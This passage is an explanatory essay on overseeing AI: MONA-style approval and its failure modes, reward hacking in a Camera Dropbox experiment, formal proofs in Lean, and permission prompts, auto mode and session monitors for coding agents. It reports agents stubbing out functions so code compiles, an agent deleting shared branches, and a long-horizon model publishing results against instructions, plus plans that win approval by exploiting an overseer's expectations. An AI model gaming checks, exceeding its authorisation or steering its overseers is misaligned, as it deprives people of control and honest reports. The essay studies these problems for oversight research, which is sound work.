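Another objection is that an AI can exploit its overseer's imagination much as it would exploit a real reward. Filan took it from *Arguments Against Myopic Training*, a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. For example, an overseer might read the first paragraph of a book that an AI is writing. She imagines how the book will continue and correctly expects it to sell well, but doesn't realise that it will sell as propaganda for AI. By approving the paragraph, she rewards the first step of a plan she would have rejected if she had understood it.

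Filan distinguished three kinds of overseer. The first doesn't see that a step leads to a high reward, so she has no reason to favour that step. The second sees the reward and the objectionable way the AI will obtain it, and refuses to approve the step. MONA fails with the third, who sees the reward but not how the AI will obtain it.

Lindner agreed, but he found it hard to think of realistic cases in which someone predicts a result that well while understanding so little of the path to it. He also distinguished between what would score best under MONA and what training is likely to find. To learn a multi-step hack, the AI has to take early steps that score at least as well as the alternatives, and he expects those steps to look strange to a human. An AI that already planned far ahead might seek out hacks that appeal to its overseer, but MONA's incentives wouldn't create such an AI.

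Cases like the ones he found hard to imagine may be quite common. Filan described an AI that sets up a company. Its overseer can reasonably expect the company to make a profit without knowing how. People do the same whenever they hire a firm because of its record. Marta could too, if the AI's earlier forecasts had all been accurate. She could approve each quota because she trusts that it will keep the catch steady, without realizing that it also keeps her skippers uninformed.

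Lindner said that the overseer in the company example had brought the outcome into her approval too early, and that the team had no general way of preventing this. An overseer could protect herself by refusing every step whose benefit she can predict but not explain. This would make the AI safer, but it would also exclude most of the strategies that Byrnes fears losing. The overseer's willingness to approve steps whose benefit she cannot explain therefore largely determines both how much performance MONA gives up and how well it protects.

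Ngo's essay also raised the possibility that an AI might plan far ahead even if its training rewards only one step at a time. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues accept this as a reasonable concern. Such an AI might reason about its own goals and choose an action that commits its later selves to them. Training wouldn't reward this directly, but it might favour AIs that are good at their tasks and also happen to think this way.

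The MONA paper also concedes that the path to a disastrous hack might look best to humans at every step. Quinn's dial is a simple example. An overseer who judges each week that one more setting is worth $10,000 would train an AI to go to 1,000. MONA removes the AI's incentive to look for such sequences, but it can't stop an overseer from approving one by her own judgement. She has to forecast where the series is going, as White's rule requires, and not just the result of the next step.

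### Tests with an overseer that had to learn

The evidence for MONA comes mainly from these small experiments. Lindner said in June 2025 that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them. They had begun with more complex tasks, but the language models of the time explored too few sensible strategies for reinforcement learning to improve their performance. In one abandoned experiment, two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried this but never settled on it, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

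In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from an agent that already knew how to do the task properly. A real overseer would be less reliable. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) replaced this ideal approval with approval learned from examples. One simple model estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the reward was the difference between the two.

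| | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data DeepMind had released, so they confirm its published result without repeating the training. Only the last row is new. The agent with learned approval didn't hack, but it also seldom did what it was supposed to do.

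Heath warns against reading the zero in that row as proof of safety, since an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the new configurations ran only once. Heath proposes longer runs to find out whether the agent would learn the task or learn to block the camera.

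## Move 37 and machine-checked proofs as tests of novelty

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, pressing down on one of Lee's stones on the line below. Players traditionally learned that pressing from the fifth line gives the opponent too much territory along the edge.

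AlphaGo contained a neural network trained on human games to estimate which moves a strong player would choose. According to DeepMind, the network estimated the chance of a person playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes the move as a complete surprise to Lee and the commentators. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, said it was not a human move and then called it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

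An overseer who had to approve every move would probably have refused move 37. An approver must decide before the game has shown where a move leads, and at that point the professionals commenting on the match suspected a mistake. The estimate that a person had a one in 10,000 chance of playing the move doesn't prove that an overseer would have refused it, because people can recognise good moves they would never have found, as Fan Hui soon did. MONA's developers accept that their method would probably have missed the move too.

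AlphaGo's moves didn't need human approval because the rules of Go define winning. A move has no effects outside the game, so AlphaGo's developers could intend "win at Go" without caring how else its moves could be described. Marta wants a steady catch for her cooperative, but she also cares about many things that this goal leaves out.

The result of a game is evidence about all its moves together, but much weaker evidence about any one of them. A move's improbability isn't evidence of its quality either. Lee won the fourth game after playing a move that AlphaGo had also estimated a person would play about once in 10,000 times, and AlphaGo responded to it badly.

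### A proof whose steps nobody has to judge

Mathematicians can get a similar guarantee from a *formal proof*, which reduces an argument to inferences so basic that a computer can check each one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, describes the aim as removing expertise and persuasion from the process. Many mathematicians use Lean, a programming language and *proof assistant* that checks such proofs.

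Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a small theorem that makes a good example: *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. In Lean, one could state and prove it like this:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
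```

The first line states the claim for any real number *x* that is at least −1. The second line factorises the expression, which Lean checks by multiplying out, and the third substitutes the factorised form for the original. The last line completes the proof using the facts that a square is never negative, that *x* + 1 is not negative when *x* is at least −1, and that the product of two non-negative numbers is not negative.

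Valid steps like these compose by construction. In Lean, a proof of "if *A*, then *B*" is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. Applying that function and then one from *B* to *C* turns a proof of *A* into a proof of *C*. Unlike the small increases on Quinn's dial, which added up to agony, a chain of valid inferences stays valid however long it becomes.

So the proof can take any route, however strange. An overseer has to trust the small program at Lean's core that checks the inferences, and understand the first line and the definitions it uses, but she doesn't have to judge the other lines.

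In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a group of its agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Quanta Magazine reported that the effort took 11 days and about 13 million lines of code, and that experts concluded it had worked. If each line had carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of error, the chance of all 13 million being correct would have been about two in a million.

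### The line that people still have to read

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose a person writes the theorem about the cubic for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) instead of real ones, and drops the condition on *x* because every natural number meets it. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. No expression can then be negative, and Lean will accept a proof of the theorem that involves no factorisation. It will also accept a proof that *x* − 5 is at least 0 for every *x*, which is false in ordinary arithmetic when *x* is 3.

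Contradictory assumptions are even worse. If a statement requires *x* to be both above 1 and below −1, Lean will accept any conclusion about *x*, because no number meets both conditions.

An expert can usually catch such slips in a one-line statement, but catching them is harder when the statement depends on hundreds of definitions, each of which may contain its own slip. Meta claimed in May 2026 to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine.

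A correct formal proof can also differ from the written argument it is supposed to confirm. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a false proof of the theorem about the cubic. The proof factorised the cubic as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the cubic equals 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A student who had written the false proof and saw only that Lean accepted the model's version might think his own was right. An AI that revises its code until Lean accepts it need not preserve a faulty argument, and may even replace a sound one with one that is easier to formalise.

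They found the same problem in much more important work. In September 2026 OpenAI published what it presented as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI's answer was that solutions can break down in finite time, and it released a long paper together with a proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a certain function using bounds on four further derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result requires five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments.

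The mismatch doesn't seem to threaten the theorem. Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, believes the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The researchers claim only that Lean has not checked the paper's argument, not that the argument is wrong. They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text. An expert may still be able to settle what a particular statement means, but the result suggests that the task will not become fully automatic.

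How much the mismatch matters depends on what people intended when they asked for a proof. They can rely on Lean if they wanted to know whether the theorem is true, but to learn why it is true they have to read the paper, and Lean doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, while Quanta Magazine gives the figure as about a third of results.

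The rest depend on human readers. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Some of the revisions changed the statements of results or their assumptions, which people would still have to judge even if every proof were in Lean.

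So far, outside mathematicians have mostly offered expectations and first impressions of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of them to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, Infobae reports. He is most concerned about those without a Lean version. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as junk. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, could not understand the manuscript on one of their favourite problems. The independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

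Experts have been more willing to accept new formal versions of older mathematics. In November the startup Axiom Math announced that it had formalised the classification of finite simple groups. The proof of this result runs to tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood it. Axiom reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Independent experts told the magazine they were satisfied with the company's formalisations. This comes close to what decomposition was supposed to achieve for an AI's plans, since people can now rely on the whole proof although nobody has ever understood all of it.

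People had at least chosen that theorem. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, and suspect that the model posed them itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, nobody intended even the statements of those theorems. This does little harm in pure mathematics, because nobody has to act on a theorem. But if an AI wrote both the safety requirements for a power station's software and the proof that the software met them, the owners would have a guarantee of something they had never asked for.

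### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

Go's rules and Lean let people accept a result without understanding how the AI reached it. Researchers can also try to teach people the concepts they lack. Schut and colleagues did this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. Inside AlphaZero's neural network, each position corresponds to a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for a list of weights, *v*, for which

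*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

whenever *z*⁺ came from a preferred line and *z*⁻ from the rejected alternative. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. They favoured solutions in which most weights were zero. A list of weights like this may represent a concept, because it picks out something the preferred lines have in common.

Most of the candidate concepts were of no use to a human student, so the researchers kept only those that passed two tests. First, after training on positions that illustrated the concept, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to get better at finding the full program's moves in other such positions. Second, the concept had to fit AlphaZero's games better than games between people, which the researchers took as a sign that it was new.

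Four leading grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied similar positions with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions. All four did better in the last stage than in the first. One went from solving none of the positions to solving about two in five, while another improved by only a few percentage points. They learned from examples alone, since the researchers had no words for the concepts. *PNAS* published this work in 2025 as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*.

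Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice or luck. The study also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, because the researchers had discarded the concepts that a weaker network failed to learn. Some good moves may have no explanation that a person could grasp. Computers have calculated the best move in every chess position with only a few pieces left, and for many of these positions nobody knows an explanation shorter than the calculation.

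Still, teaching can help people understand what they approve, which Lean doesn't do. A grandmaster who has learned a concept can see the point of moves she would have rejected before, and she can test the concept by playing with it. If an AI taught Marta a concept of "fair rotation" that made its fishing schedule look good, she would have no such test, and learning the concept might only make her easier to persuade.

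### Checking against inventing

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how far people can rely on checking. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that no output of a very capable AI could be both powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI and safe for humans to check. He reasoned that if people can't already prevent this themselves, a plan that succeeds must depend on facts they don't know, so they can't work out everything the plan would do. Christiano replied that this doesn't match experience in research and development, where checking a result is nearly always much easier than producing it.

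3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science, illustrates Christiano's point. The task is to find yes-or-no values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of conditions. With 30 variables there are more than a billion combinations, but anyone can check a proposed one by reading through the list once. Most experts have believed that the effort needed to find a solution must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have disproved this. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, including two who helped to formulate the hypothesis, are coordinating the review. If the claim holds, solutions will be easier to find than most experts believed, and as easy to check as before.

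Checking that *no* combination satisfies the conditions may be much harder, because there is no single combination to look at. "This plan will harm nobody" is a claim of that kind, since it covers every effect the plan might have, including effects for which the overseer has no concept. This problem doesn't arise for a theorem, because its statement contains everything the proof has to establish.

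Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't apply to every strategy that people could not have foreseen. For example, people can safely accept a machine-checked proof that none of them could have invented. His argument is much stronger for plans whose important effects nobody can list in advance, which is the kind he was writing about.

| Task | What people can check | What they may miss | Whose view it favours |
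|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | Who won | Nothing that matters in the game | Christiano's |
| Proving a theorem | The statement, with Lean checking the proof | A wrong definition, or why the theorem is true | Christiano's |
| Writing software to a formal specification | That the software meets the specification | Whatever the specification leaves out | Christiano's, if the specification is complete |
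| Developing a drug | The results of trials | Rare or late side effects | Christiano's in part, because trials can stop early |
| Managing a fishery for twenty years | Legal limits and the first years' catch | Later effects, and effects nobody thought to measure | Mostly Yudkowsky's |
| Taking an irreversible step that affects the whole world | The AI's forecasts and reasons | Most of the effects, until it is too late | Yudkowsky's |

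Christiano's comparison is also less favourable when an AI invents and people check. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint. Checking was much quicker, but a machine did both. The average result in the October release took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, while experts typically need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times. For the manuscripts without a Lean version, checking may therefore take far longer than inventing did.

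An overseer can reduce this burden by separating what she can state exactly from what she can't. Marta could ask for a proof that the total catch never exceeds the legal limit and that each boat's quotas add up to at least what it landed last year. She could accept the proof without understanding the schedule. But she wouldn't learn from it whether her skippers could predict their own quotas, unless she had thought to include that in the statement to be proved.

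## Permission prompts and plan approval in AI agents today

Where a proof isn't possible, someone has to look at what the AI proposes and accept or refuse it. People already do this many times a day when they use *coding agents*, which are language models that can change files and run commands on the user's computer. Most published figures on how people respond are about Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

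Agents ask for approval in two main ways. A *permission prompt* appears just before an action and shows, for example, the command the agent is about to run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the default was to ask before every command and file change, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away. With *plan approval*, the agent first writes out its steps and starts work only when the user accepts them. A plan contains less detail than the prompts, but it outlines what each step is for, which a prompt leaves out.

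### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A few months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate for prompts. It also described *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

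A high approval rate is what one would expect if the agent almost always proposes something harmless, but also if users click without reading. Let *b* be the share of proposals that users ought to refuse, *d* the share of those that they do refuse, and *f* the share of good proposals that they refuse anyway. The share they reject is then

*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*.

Very different values can produce the same 3%. In these invented cases, users reject 30 proposals out of 1,000:

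| | Bad proposals | Bad ones refused | Good ones refused | Bad ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive users | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Inattentive users, mostly harmless agent | 10 | 1 | 29 | 9 |
| Inattentive users, careless agent | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |

The approval rate also leaves out every prompt that users have switched off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

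People approve fewer steps by hand as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from a study Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let about 20% of sessions run without any manual approval, while users with about 750 sessions let more than 40% run that way. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong.

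Part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings as they get to know the product, according to the study's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up.

Interrupting an agent works well for mistakes that the user can undo. But in one of the incidents behind Anthropic's new design, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code repository). The agent set out to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The user intended the work under the description "cleaning up", not "deleting shared branches". A prompt before the deletion could have revealed the difference if the user read it.

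### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested whether people read permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

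Unlike Ought's judges, the testers had the context they needed, because the danger was visible in the command. Inattention is the likelier explanation. If dangerous proposals are rare in ordinary use, the result fits the table's case of inattentive users with a mostly harmless agent, where nearly all refusals are unrelated to danger.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people may take more care with their own files. The decline over a session may also overstate the effect of fatigue, since hasty testers would get through more prompts and so account for more of the later responses. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check called auto mode. But even if real users caught clearly dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still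 approve more than half of them.

Auto mode, in which another model permits or blocks each risky action, stopped 89% of the same commands. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users may choose manual approval for riskier work.

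The automatic check can also misjudge what users intend. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's words covered the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to the code) does not by itself authorise the agent to overwrite the record of earlier changes. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for a person who carefully reviews every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

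### Editing and supervising an agent's plan

Anthropic takes the 39% rejection rate for plans as a sign that people examine them more closely than permission prompts. That is plausible, since a plan usually comes once, before the user is absorbed in other work. But users may also reject a plan because it made them think of a better design, or because they had left something out of their request. Testing whether users notice faults requires showing them plans with known faults.

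*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time. The agent planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, including paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Three of its plans were correct and three had flaws.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could only accept the agent's plan and its results. Another could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. A third group supervised the execution, approving each action, giving feedback or choosing a different action. The last group could edit the plan and also supervised the execution. The table shows how often the final result was correct in three of the tasks and on average.

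| Task | No involvement | Edited the plan | Supervised the actions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Changing an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The differences across all six tasks were not statistically significant, but the individual tasks show what each kind of involvement can do. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. A tutorial had explained that participants could fix this by splitting the step, but few managed it. None of the 64 people who only supervised the actions got the right result, because they could correct any action the agent proposed but couldn't add the missing one.

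Editing made the alarm plan worse. The plan had the highest possible rating of 5 before anyone edited it, and its average rating fell to 4.3 among people who edited it without supervising the actions. The plan for the trip to Japan was also correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervision helped, although more than three quarters of the supervised trips still went wrong.

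Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The two groups that could not edit plans trusted both flawed and correct plans about 87% of the time (averaging the published figures for the two groups), so their trust did not indicate which plans had flaws.

Some of this trust was reasonable, because the flawed plan for the credit card bill still led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. But at least 80% of the people in each of these groups trusted the currency plan, which never worked unless someone edited it. Neither editing the plans nor supervising the actions made people's trust more accurate.

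He and colleagues suggest that the plans seemed trustworthy because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." People who edited plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plans, than people who only received them.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence about current agents, which use far better models and can usually take several actions to complete one step. The participants were also paid to do tasks that weren't their own, so they had less reason than Claude Code's users to care about the result. But the study does show that asking people for approval, or even for edits, doesn't by itself make them notice a fault.

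The researchers propose letting the agent run its plan in a simulation first, so the user can check the steps and their results. They also recommend letting people change the plan after work has begun. In the currency task, someone who noticed the missing transaction could then have added it.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Some projects are too large for anyone to approve every step. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used a pre-release Anthropic model to move Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He describes the process in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), where he also discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

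The original contained 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, and the port took 11 days. That is

535,496 ÷ 11 ≈ 48,700 lines a day.

In an eight-hour day, someone would have to read about 100 lines a minute to get through the original code, before looking at any of the translation. The finished change added more than a million lines. Sumner, the only engineer, ran about 50 automated workflows, in which up to 64 copies of Claude wrote, reviewed and corrected code at the same time.

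He therefore intended the result under a description such as "the same Bun, in Rust", with the same architecture and features and as few changes in behaviour as possible, rather than line by line. This description had a good deal of content because he had written the first version of Bun himself. He and Claude spent about three hours working out how patterns in one language should correspond to patterns in the other, which Claude turned into a guide. A second document recorded how long the program needed to keep each piece of data. He then tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

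Sumner knew the overall design, like the client who has seen the drawings of the house, and could explain what any part of the program was for.

Tests mostly took the place of step approval. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in, so the same tests could check the old program and the new one. On one version of Linux, they make almost 1.4 million checks. At least two copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of work. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to look for ways it could be wrong.

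Sumner read a lot of the code and checked whether the reviewers were catching real mistakes. When a mistake recurred, he changed the instructions that produced it instead of correcting each instance by hand. He accepted the port once all the tests had passed on six platforms and he had confirmed that they were really running.

Before that, two problems arose that a person approving single steps might well have missed. Several agents were working in the same folder and used ordinary commands for setting aside or discarding unfinished changes. These commands are safe for a developer working alone, but here the agents disrupted one another's work. An approver would have needed to know what the other agents were doing to see the problem. Sumner banned the commands.

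The other problem came from a description that was too weak. He wanted all the parts of the program to compile, or translate into a form the computer can run. Some agents achieved this by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long justification, and after a few hours the problem stopped.

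The tests also had gaps. Sumner lists 19 known *regressions*, things that worked before the port and failed after it. His team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a value and added a file to a list. In Zig, the line ran in every version of the program, but its Rust counterpart did not run in the release version, so the file was never added and a feature for updating web pages during development sometimes broke. Someone comparing the two lines side by side could easily have approved the translation.

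An agent caused another regression by leaving a temporary number in the code. This lowered the limit on long filenames Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Sumner had not intended that limit under any description, and the tests had not covered it.

The port nevertheless seems to work well. Claude Code has run on it since June, which the programmer Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the new version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code. Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs and estimates that porting it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year.

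He could rely on tests because the old program defined what most of the new one should do. The port also didn't require a strategy that he wouldn't have recognised as good. Marta has no fishing schedule that already does what she wants.

### Reviewing what a series of actions leads to

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built for long tasks and used internally. The model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but it also took actions that its users had not authorised. In one case, it found a better way to train a small language model and published the result on a public site, despite instructions to report it only within the company. OpenAI paused access to the model.

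OpenAI explains that many safeguards judge one action at a time, blocking actions that aren't allowed and prompting the user about sensitive ones. Each step can pass such a check while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. People can also divide harmful work into parts that each look harmless. OpenAI concludes that someone must also ask what outcome a sequence of actions is leading to. This is close to asking Anscombe's question "why?" about the whole sequence.

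OpenAI added a monitor that examines the whole session as it develops, pauses it if something looks wrong, and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The size of the improvement is uncertain because OpenAI published no detection rates and the model may have behaved differently from one replay to the next.

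People may pay more attention to an occasional alert about a whole session than to a prompt before each action, since few testers noticed a dangerous command after 50 prompts. But the user then has to understand hours or days of work before deciding, and OpenAI gives no figures on how well people do this.

Such a monitor could access all 14,600 of Marta's quotas and detect that no skipper could predict his own. Whether it would pause the schedule over this depends on whether it classified the skippers' ignorance as a harm, which Marta did not think to mention when she asked for a steady catch.
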